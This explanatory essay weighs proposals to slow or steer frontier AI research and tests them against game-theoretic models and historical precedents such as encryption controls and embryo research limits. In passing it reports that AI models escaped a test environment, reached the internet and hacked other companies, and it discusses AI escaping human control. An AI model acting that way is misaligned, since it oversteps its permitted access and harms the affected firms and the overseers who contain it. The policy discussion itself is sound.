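# Slowing AI research or steering it: what is feasible and what the evidence shows

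## What do slowing and steering AI research mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and several rivals in China. Many AI researchers, including some who run these companies, fear that later models could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Some of them want frontier AI to develop more slowly, or to stop for a time. Others believe that nobody can slow it, or that nobody should, and would rather change what researchers work on so that protective work comes first. These two approaches are called slowing and steering, but each label covers several quite different proposals, and an argument against one proposal often does not apply to the others.

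### What goes into a frontier model

A developer makes a model by training it. Specialised chips process an enormous amount of text, code and exercises, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it does well on them. Compute is the computing power used to train models, try out new ideas and run finished models for customers (inference). Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model, and algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability from less compute. Development also depends on data, some of which now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which helps companies that have fallen behind to catch up. Development also needs researchers to decide what to try.

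These ingredients can partly substitute for one another. A company short of chips can look for more efficient methods, although it needs chips to test them. Anyone who hopes to slow AI by limiting a single ingredient has to account for this substitution.

AI models increasingly do part of the research themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own software, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that AI research takes two skills, software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. In engineering, the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. The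 evidence on taste is thinner, but in one Anthropic project, models that proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said the company had not reached that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), later used it more loosely, for models helping people build the next generation, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Because the definitions differ, both statements can be true. How much this partial version speeds up AI progress is less settled. Amodei thought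 it had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, while Fist and Khan, writing a month before him, had found the evidence unclear. They also warned that scarce compute, scarce data or diminishing returns could offset the extra research effort.

Capabilities research makes AI models able to do more. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intended for them. The same organisations do both capabilities and safety research. In his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capabilities companies. He compared this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

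### Pause, ban, slowdown, delayed release

A pause is a halt to some defined part of AI development, such as large training runs, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. A pause can also depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find them. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause in that situation.

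Pauses also differ in scope, from one model at one company to every frontier company in a country. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in 2026. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that the US government could make every American frontier company spend all its compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. A common worry about any pause is an overhang, in which unused compute or methods build up during the pause and allow a rapid jump when it ends.

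A ban has no end date, though it can have conditions for lifting it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by more than 134,000 people, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier capabilities grow, and writers in 2026 often call it "pacing". Training continues, but new models arrive later or in smaller steps. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Lifland and colleagues described more mechanical versions. One is a compute cap, which limits the share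 of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research. With their example figures, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety work that it publishes, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Another is a waiting period before a newly trained model may help build its successors, for which they suggested perhaps nine months.

In a delayed release, a company has built a model but makes the public wait for it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as recent cases of suspended or delayed releases. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could realistically hold new capabilities back from the public, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow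 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A delay can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals while others fix the weaknesses it would exploit, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model in-house to build the next one. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, Fist and Khan noted, and if progress accelerates, the same delay will leave a wider gap between what a company has and what everyone else has.

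### Safety research, defences, safer substitutes

Steering means changing which research people do, without necessarily changing the overall rate of progress. The most familiar way to steer is to increase safety research. A funder can pay for it, a company can move staff or chips to it, or a government can require it. The 2023 letter called for this alongside a pause, asking developers to refocus on making existing systems more interpretable, robust and aligned.

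Another kind is developing more defensive technology. This leaves the AI model as it is and makes the world harder to damage, for example through software with fewer security flaws or better protective equipment against engineered viruses. AI can help to build such defences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expected well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The wider idea of reducing risk by developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against is called differential technology development.

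Steering can also mean replacing risky designs with safer ones. Developers would still build capable AI, but by a method that is easier to understand or control, usually with some loss of performance. Lifland and colleagues imagined companies agreeing on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, which a company would accept only if some rule rewarded it for lower risk.

That example would count as a slowdown too, because the same compute would produce less capability. Slowing and steering also overlap when a researcher moves from capabilities work to safety work, since capabilities research loses the effort that safety research gains. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts such shifts among the ways of slowing dangerous AI. So a person can favour steering and get some slowing along with it, or the reverse. In practice, the camps differ over whether they want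 anyone to hold back frontier capabilities on purpose.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

Before 2022 safety researchers rarely argued for slowing AI, and in December of that year Grace wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea. The open letter of March 2023 brought it to a wide public. More than 31,000 people signed, including Musk, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. According to The Indian Express, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. Within days the organisers had to explain, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products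 already on the market. The letter had asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but neither happened.

Three years later the pressure came from inside the companies. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). In July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

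*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately hold back automated AI development if it ever had to, but it did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may then need more time, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. Some coverage went further than the text, including the CNN report by Gold (2026) and its headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

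The modest request let people with very different views sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. An early tally quoted by Mowshowitz, using LinkedIn headcounts, put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the average employee thinks, but better evidence of the leadership's views, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and Anthropic and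 OpenAI endorsed it.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went beyond the letter and called for a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building AI and the Hugging Face attack. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all voiced support within days. But President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By November Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, though he still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

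### Tractability as a chain of questions

Tractability is how much change in an outcome one can expect from a given amount of effort. People often argue about whether slowing AI is "feasible" as if that were one question. It is at least four:

1. Will a company, a funder or a government adopt the measure?
2. Will the people it binds obey it, and can anyone tell if they do not?
3. If they obey, does the pace or direction of research change?
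4. Does that change lower the risk?

Each question matters only if the answer to the one before it is yes, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown law has a 30% chance of passing, a 70% chance of being obeyed if it passes, and a 70% chance of slowing progress if companies obey it. The chance of all three is about 15%. If the slowdown would then cut the probability of a catastrophe by four percentage points, campaigning for the law would cut it by about 0.6 points at most. That may still be worthwhile, depending on what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. Real measures are more complicated, because companies can partly comply with a law and a law strict enough to matter is harder to pass.

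AI labs did not adopt the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The tools that the 2026 signatories want would mostly help with compliance, since a company has little reason to hold back if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees serves the same purpose. A compute cap could be adopted and obeyed but still fail to change the pace of AI progress if better algorithms made up for the missing chips. A pause could also work as designed without making anyone safer. Amodei thinks this of the 2023 proposal because he considers the models of the time too weak to have taught researchers much about the dangerous ones. A pause could even make people less safe if an overhang builds up or a less careful developer takes the lead.

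The same four questions apply to steering, but it tends to have trouble with different ones. Adoption is easy, because a foundation can start funding safety research right away without anyone's permission. But the grantees may do capabilities work under a safety label, or work that a company would have paid for anyway. Even a good safety method lowers the risk only if frontier AI companies use it.

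## Why did many safety researchers prefer steering to slowing?

Safety researchers who did not try to slow AI before 2022 had three reasons, which anyone who wants to slow it still has to address. Nobody could be sure that slowing AI would make the world safer. Even if it would, safety research had so little funding that expanding it slightly seemed likely to do far more good than slightly reducing capabilities research. Trying to slow AI might also alienate AI researchers, whose help anyone would need to make AI safe.

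### The sums

Someone might think slowing AI has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit would then be a fifth (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) of what it would be if they were certain that slowing lowers the risk, and at 50:50 it would be zero.

There were reasons to doubt that slowing AI would reduce overall risk. Advanced AI might help against other global catastrophes, so the sooner it came, the less time the world would spend exposed to them. In 2015, Nick Beckstead of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that, on a simple reading of some survey results, speeding up AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. A delay might also create an overhang.

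The comparison of safety with capabilities research needs an assumption about returns. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A simple way to represent this is to let benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount:

benefit = ln(safety spending) − ln(capabilities spending)

If annual spending is $1 million on safety and $10 billion on capabilities, raising safety spending to $10 million adds ln 10, or 2.30. Cutting capabilities spending by 1%, to $9.9 billion, adds ln(10/9.9), or about 0.01. If the same effort could achieve either, raising safety spending would do about 230 times as much good. The fivefold discount for doubt about slowing increases that ratio to about 1,150. This calculation only illustrates the argument, because nobody has measured the returns and the spending figures are round numbers.

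### Where the sums are fragile

It isn't obvious that the two logarithms should count equally. One justification is that what matters is the total safety research done before dangerous AI arrives, which is the yearly amount times the number of years. If a 1% cut in capabilities research delays dangerous AI by 1%, safety researchers get 1% more done, and the logarithm of the total rises by 0.01. This justifies equal weights only if the extra time has no other use, such as passing laws. Still, the capabilities term would have to count 230 times as much as the safety term for the two options to be equally good, so this objection alone doesn't defeat the argument.

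The cost of each option matters more. Raising safety spending from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million, but nobody knows what it costs to make an industry spend $100 million less. A campaign that could do this for about $39,000 would be as effective per dollar as the safety spending, before any discount.

The gain also depends on how much the field already spends. The same $9 million adds only 0.086 if the field spends $100 million, and 0.009 if it spends $1 billion, slightly less than the 0.01 from slowing. So the argument for steering weakens as more people act on it, although a 1% cut also gets harder as the industry grows.

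Returns may not be logarithmic, because some problems have thresholds. If no safety method works until the field spends $50 million, going from $1 million to $10 million achieves nothing, while the last few million before the threshold are worth a great deal. Money that arrives too quickly can also pay for work that only looks like safety research.

The calculations also assume that slowing happens one discouraged researcher or cancelled grant at a time, but a law could do much more. Suppose a $9 million campaign had a 10% chance of producing a law that halved capabilities research. Its expected gain would be 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07, close to the 0.086 from giving the same money to a $100 million safety field. With the 60:40 discount, the campaign would be about a sixth as good as the safety donation. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how confident one is that slowing helps, and that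 confidence should vary with the measure. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, opposes a pause by the United States alone but supports international agreements under which governments restrain their companies together.

A law might also slow the wrong research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We can prevent progress* was confident that the US government could slow AI development with bureaucracy, but suspected that this would slow safety work more. In the formula, if both kinds of research fall by the same percentage, the benefit is zero.

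### Could going faster be safer?

Some people went further and argued that speed itself could help. The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed their reasoning in March 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. OpenAI had just said in a statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, that society would adapt better to a series of gradually stronger models. Alexander pointed out that this supports releasing one model, waiting until people have adapted, and then releasing the next. OpenAI was moving much faster than that, so he guessed at three further arguments for its pace.

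- Careful companies have a lead, perhaps two years, which they can spend only once. Researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the companies should keep racing now and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous.
- Research today uses up the easy improvements in algorithms. Later progress then depends on compute, which grows slowly and visibly. Without that research, a model slightly smarter than people might find the improvements itself and become far smarter before anyone noticed.
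- At some point an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments and companies act. Going faster now might leave more time between that event and the arrival of truly dangerous AI.

Alexander doubted all of them. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, so OpenAI's lead had not lasted. Alignment researchers told him that they were already fully occupied with existing models. Every version of the plan also relies on companies and governments behaving well later, when the stakes are higher. The downside, however, was immediate. The forecast for superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031, cutting the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought that change was somewhat excessive.

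The third argument has held up better. The employees' letter came a week after the Hugging Face attack, which Axios reported also hit a second company, Modal Labs. But that sequence doesn't show whether the earlier speed gained any extra time.

### Grace's case for trying

The best-known challenge to the preference for steering came from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts in December 2022. She mainly objected to a double standard. For about fifteen years, people worried about AI had pursued the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a superintelligence good enough to protect the world. When that went badly and someone suggested stopping others from building a dangerous one, the same people said that coordinating so many actors was unrealistic. Grace tentatively thought slowing AI was probably worth trying, and she was more confident that nobody had shown it to be harder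 than alignment.

Much of the essay answers objections she had heard in conversation:

- Technology is unstoppable. Grace replied that the world already forgoes valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics, human cloning among them.
- Coordination would take something like a world government. Grace pointed out that almost nobody wears Victorian dress, although many people find it beautiful, and no treaty forbids it. Stigma and imitation can coordinate people, and countries with similar interests can arrive at similar rules separately.
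- Ordinary people will never understand the risk. Grace had discussed it with Uber drivers and other strangers without trouble, and the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would bring a decent slowdown, though she admitted to having little evidence.
- Regulators don't understand AI. They don't need to, in Grace's view, because slowing something down takes far less understanding than making it work well.
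- A delay of a few years is too short to matter. One year gives safety researchers another year of work, and public opinion or relations between countries may change in the meantime.

Her guess about the lab leaders now looks too optimistic, because persuading them of the danger wasn't enough to make them slow down. Shulman names Elon Musk and Dario Amodei as people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and both went on to run frontier AI companies. He thinks most leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors.

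### Is it really an arms race?

Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published four months earlier, had raised the possibility that slowing would just let less careful companies or countries take the lead. Grace answered with some simple games in which two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. A side that builds loses one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then added a chance that AI built by either side destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten units. The table shows one side's payoffs.

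| | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of disaster, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, which is the classic arms race. If building is certain to end in disaster, each side does better by holding back, even if its rival builds. At a 50% risk, each side does best by copying its rival, building if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10) and holding back if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1).

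With Grace's numbers, that middle region runs from a 45% to a 90% chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which falls below zero once p passes 45%, while building against a rival who builds stays worthwhile until p reaches 90%. Her numbers are invented, and she notes that extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8% and the upper one stays at 90%. Over most plausible levels of risk, then, two well-informed sides could both hold back, but neither should do so if it expects the other to build. This supports agreements that each side can check more than it supports stopping alone.

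The games leave out an important fact, which is that companies repeatedly choose whether to make a slightly better model, rather than choosing once whether to build dangerous AI. Most of these steps bring profit and do no great harm, and nobody knows which one would be fatal. If 99 companies judge the next step too risky and one disagrees, that one can still take it. Shulman describes how the risk keeps rising as a company compares the risk it would add with what its rivals are already doing, finds the difference small, and goes ahead, which sets a riskier baseline for everyone else.

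Grace also built a model in which two sides divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and each side gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. The other side's best choice is then to put everything into safety, because this makes the likely winner much safer, even though it gives up any chance of winning itself. The example weakens the case for racing, but it supports steering at least as much as slowing. The result depends on the rival using the safety research.

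Alexander himself made a related point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the United States does not base its car policy on winning a "car race" with China. He argued that talk of an AI race makes sense only on particular assumptions, such as that AI could destroy humanity and careful companies therefore want to reach the dangerous point first, and that people who talk of a race often don't hold those assumptions. He also objected to being cited as an authority against slowing AI. In March 2023 he wrote that he was "not against it" and complained that people were treating *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as if it settled the matter, when he had meant it as an overview of opinions.

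### The worry about turning against technology

Many safety researchers like technology and became interested in AI because they had high hopes for it. Grace listed some of the feelings involved: hope of living to see AI's benefits, enjoyment of a deep intellectual problem, and discomfort at siding with Luddites. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argued that safety and capabilities researchers both envision a technological utopia reached through AGI, and disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. It compared safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines. It called for more counterparts to the advocates of solar or nuclear power, meaning people who would pursue space travel or longer lives without assuming that AGI is the way to achieve them.

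Grace answered that rejecting one bad technology is no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste. But she wants people to choose good technologies over bad ones, and she also takes comfort in the fact that ignorant regulators and vague public dislike can slow a whole field. These positions are in tension, because such crude forces may well stop the wrong things. Opposition to nuclear technology, for instance, held back power stations more than weapons. People who credit technology with most of humanity's gains therefore want a strong reason before stopping any of it, and they prefer a narrow rule to general hostility.

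Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* made a different complaint, calling it silly to assume that slower development would be more careful, since advocates never explain why. That is unfair to Grace, who named some mechanisms but did not estimate how much they would achieve.

### Would AI researchers become enemies?

One reason for preferring steering was the fear of antagonizing AI researchers, who have far more money and influence than safety advocates. In the 2010s many AI researchers thought worries about AI were foolish but harmless, and others thought them important but kept working on capabilities. Safety advocates feared that if they became known for trying to stop that work, this tolerance would turn into hostility and they would lose the people best placed to make AI safe. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push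 for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and Luddites.

Alexander's essay, carried by the SSC Podcast, also described the opposite approach. Safety advocates could copy environmentalists by showing some disapproval when a friend joins a capabilities team and lobbying for rules that might hamstring the industry. He cited the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that had effectively stopped an industry.

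Grace disagreed that asking for caution would betray AI researchers, since most of them don't want to destroy the world either. She allowed that asking carried a practical risk, since researchers might punish those who did. If that risk was too great for the safety community, someone outside it could ask. There is some reason to think that outsiders would even help. *Corporate campaigns work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many academics who study social movements think having both radical and moderate groups matters for success, and that radical tactics seem to increase support for the moderates. Those findings come from other movements, though, and may not apply to a few thousand specialists who could stop listening.

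The employees' letter of 2026 is strong evidence against the strong version of the fear, that discussing a slowdown would make enemies of all AI researchers. After three years of public campaigning for a pause, senior people in the AI industry signed the letter, which asked for ways to slow the industry down. Willison noted that the signers included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

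A weaker version of the argument still holds. Most employees at the largest companies didn't sign the letter, and it asked for tools to use later, so nobody would lose a project or a job today. A compute cap or a long waiting period might get less support, especially if outsiders demanded it.

The years of staying friendly may have helped the letter get signatures. By 2022, Grace observed, many safety people had gone into capabilities work and some were running the companies, so there were sympathetic insiders to sign. But a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* blamed the same community for creating the AGI race.

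## What does history show about holding back a technology?

Grace responded to people who call technology unstoppable by arguing that the world already does without several valuable technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful statement of the opposing view in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly provide. Bostrom reasoned that even if nobody funds a particular line of research, better instruments and knowledge from other fields keep making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough.

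The conjecture may be false. People might never achieve some capability however long they tried, or might never build something they could have built. The conjecture is also almost impossible to test, because a technology that doesn't exist today may still be developed in 300 years.

If Bostrom's claim is true, superintelligence can't be banned forever while the rest of science carries on, but a delay may still be possible. Bostrom left open when each capability arrives, in what order, and whether anyone uses it, and the timing can vary a great deal. Charles Babbage envisaged a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. The Oxford researcher Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according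 to Grace nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to hold back either invention, so these cases don't show how much delay people can add on purpose, which is the historical question for a slowdown.

### Encryption and embryo research

Until the 1970s, almost no one but governments and their armed forces had strong encryption. In 1976 two American researchers published a method that let strangers exchange secret messages over ordinary networks. The US government feared losing its ability to read foreign communications, so it used arms-export rules to slow the spread of strong encryption. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how officials in the mid-1990s usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles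 the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made weaker versions for foreign customers. Smaller companies often couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well.

While the United States restricted encryption exports, foreign programmers supplied the products instead. By June 1999 more than 500 companies in nearly 70 countries outside the United States made or distributed encryption products, which were on average about as good as the American ones. The Clinton administration began to relax the rules in 1996 and had removed nearly all of them by January 2000. In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled against the administration, agreeing that licensing the export of encryption code violated the right to free speech, according to the Congressional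 Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Rules against publishing AI algorithms could face the same objection.

Kehl and colleagues, who were arguing against new limits on encryption, treat the controls as a failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead cites the controls as a precedent for restricting AI research, arguing that they held back private encryption until 1996. The controls probably don't account for all of that twenty-year delay, because commercial demand for encryption took off only in the mid-1990s. Once it did, the controls collapsed within about five years.

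The United States limited embryo research by restricting federal funding. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for work on embryonic stem cells, but only with cell lines that already existed. Sandberg puts the number of those lines at 61, while the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts it at 21. Bush's restriction lasted until March 2009. Private donors and state governments could still fund any embryo research they chose.

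Two teams measured the effect of the 2001 policy. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked papers that cited the field's founding work and compared them with papers on RNA interference, a genetic discovery of the same period that the policy didn't affect. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite universities found other money, and some researchers worked with partners abroad. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications and found no significant overall effect by 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of papers on embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference. State governments had provided funding, including $250 million in 2007 alone. The policy therefore seems to have delayed the field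 by two or three years in one country.

Outright legal bans look stronger than limits on public funding. Vakili and colleagues also examined ten countries with tight laws or strong cultural resistance, including Germany, France and Japan. These countries produced 11% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of those on other stem cells. Other countries continued the work, so the bans did more to move it than to prevent it. Limiting public funding looks even weaker for AI, because frontier companies already run on private money.

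### Cloning, lasers, weather and the bomb

After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, most countries condemned or banned human cloning, and the restriction appears to have worked. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. Grace is more impressed, because countries have also mostly avoided genetically altering people, without any explicit agreement, even though doing it might have made them more competitive. A Chinese scientist did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it.

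Low demand also helps to explain the ban on blinding lasers. A United Nations protocol of October 1995, in force since July 1998, forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. States have largely kept to it, but few seem to want such weapons, and some have developed lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily or disable sensors.

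It is even harder to tell what the ban on weather weapons achieved. The United States tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, and a 1977 treaty then prohibited military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas credits treaties with ending these programmes (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). But cloud seeding was limited and unreliable at the time, as Sandberg points out. Nobody has a militarily useful version today, so the treaty may look successful only because the weapon doesn't work.

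Nuclear weapons work, and many governments have wanted them. The first attempt to control them, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have handed all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports as one lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technical lead. Later efforts did better. Governments couldn't keep the science secret, but they could restrict access to the rare materials and large, specialised plants that a bomb needs. Sandberg judges that political pressure did more than the law. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

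Nuclear non-proliferation is the best example of restraint against strong demand, but it mainly stopped more countries from getting the bomb. The countries that already had nuclear weapons kept improving them. An AI policy modelled on it would stop new companies from reaching the frontier, but a slowdown has to restrain the companies already there.

### Two pauses in biology

The closest parallels to an AI pause are two occasions when biologists stopped a defined set of experiments until there were safety rules for them. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They were responding to worries about biohazards, according to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025). In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to draw up guidelines. The voluntary halt lasted only months,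 and the research resumed under rules that still prohibited some experiments.

The second pause came from the US government, which in October 2014 stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals. As with stem cells, the binding restriction covered only federal money, so it could not stop privately funded or foreign laboratories.

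Academic biologists were unusually easy to restrain. Sandberg observes that bans affect research more than they affect finished technologies, because researchers mostly work in the open, try to obey the law, and depend on others for grants and prestige. In 1974 the genetic-engineering industry also hardly existed, so few companies could object. Genentech, one of the first, was founded two years later. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientists may be able to hold themselves back, but that companies, which are now racing for profit in AI, rarely do. AI researchers in 2026 mostly work for such companies, so Asilomar is weaker evidence for an AI pause than its frequent mention suggests.

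### Frontier AI against Sandberg's conditions

From cases like these, Sandberg concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (or its use is obvious), if few people want it, or if there is a single point of decision and enforcement. His example of good enforcement is a 2006 US law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Some gamblers got round it, but no large industry aimed at Americans developed.

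The table applies his conditions to the clearest cases and to AI. The ratings are rough.

| Technology | Large, visible infrastructure? | Few want it? | Single point of decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No | No | No | Controls collapsed |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Ban has held |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | Ban has mostly held |
| Online gambling in the US | No | No | Yes, payment firms | Growth limited |
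| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Few new owners |
| AI chips and data centres | Yes | No | Partly | Open |
| AI algorithms and trained models | No | No | No | Open |

One condition was enough in each successful case. When many people wanted a technology, the restriction controlled something they couldn't do without, such as enriched uranium or a bank transfer. For AI, the obvious candidate is chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips.

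AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a data centre where a company trains an AI model may look the same from the outside as one where it updates a search engine. Anyone enforcing a limit on training would need to inspect how companies use their chips as well as where they keep them.

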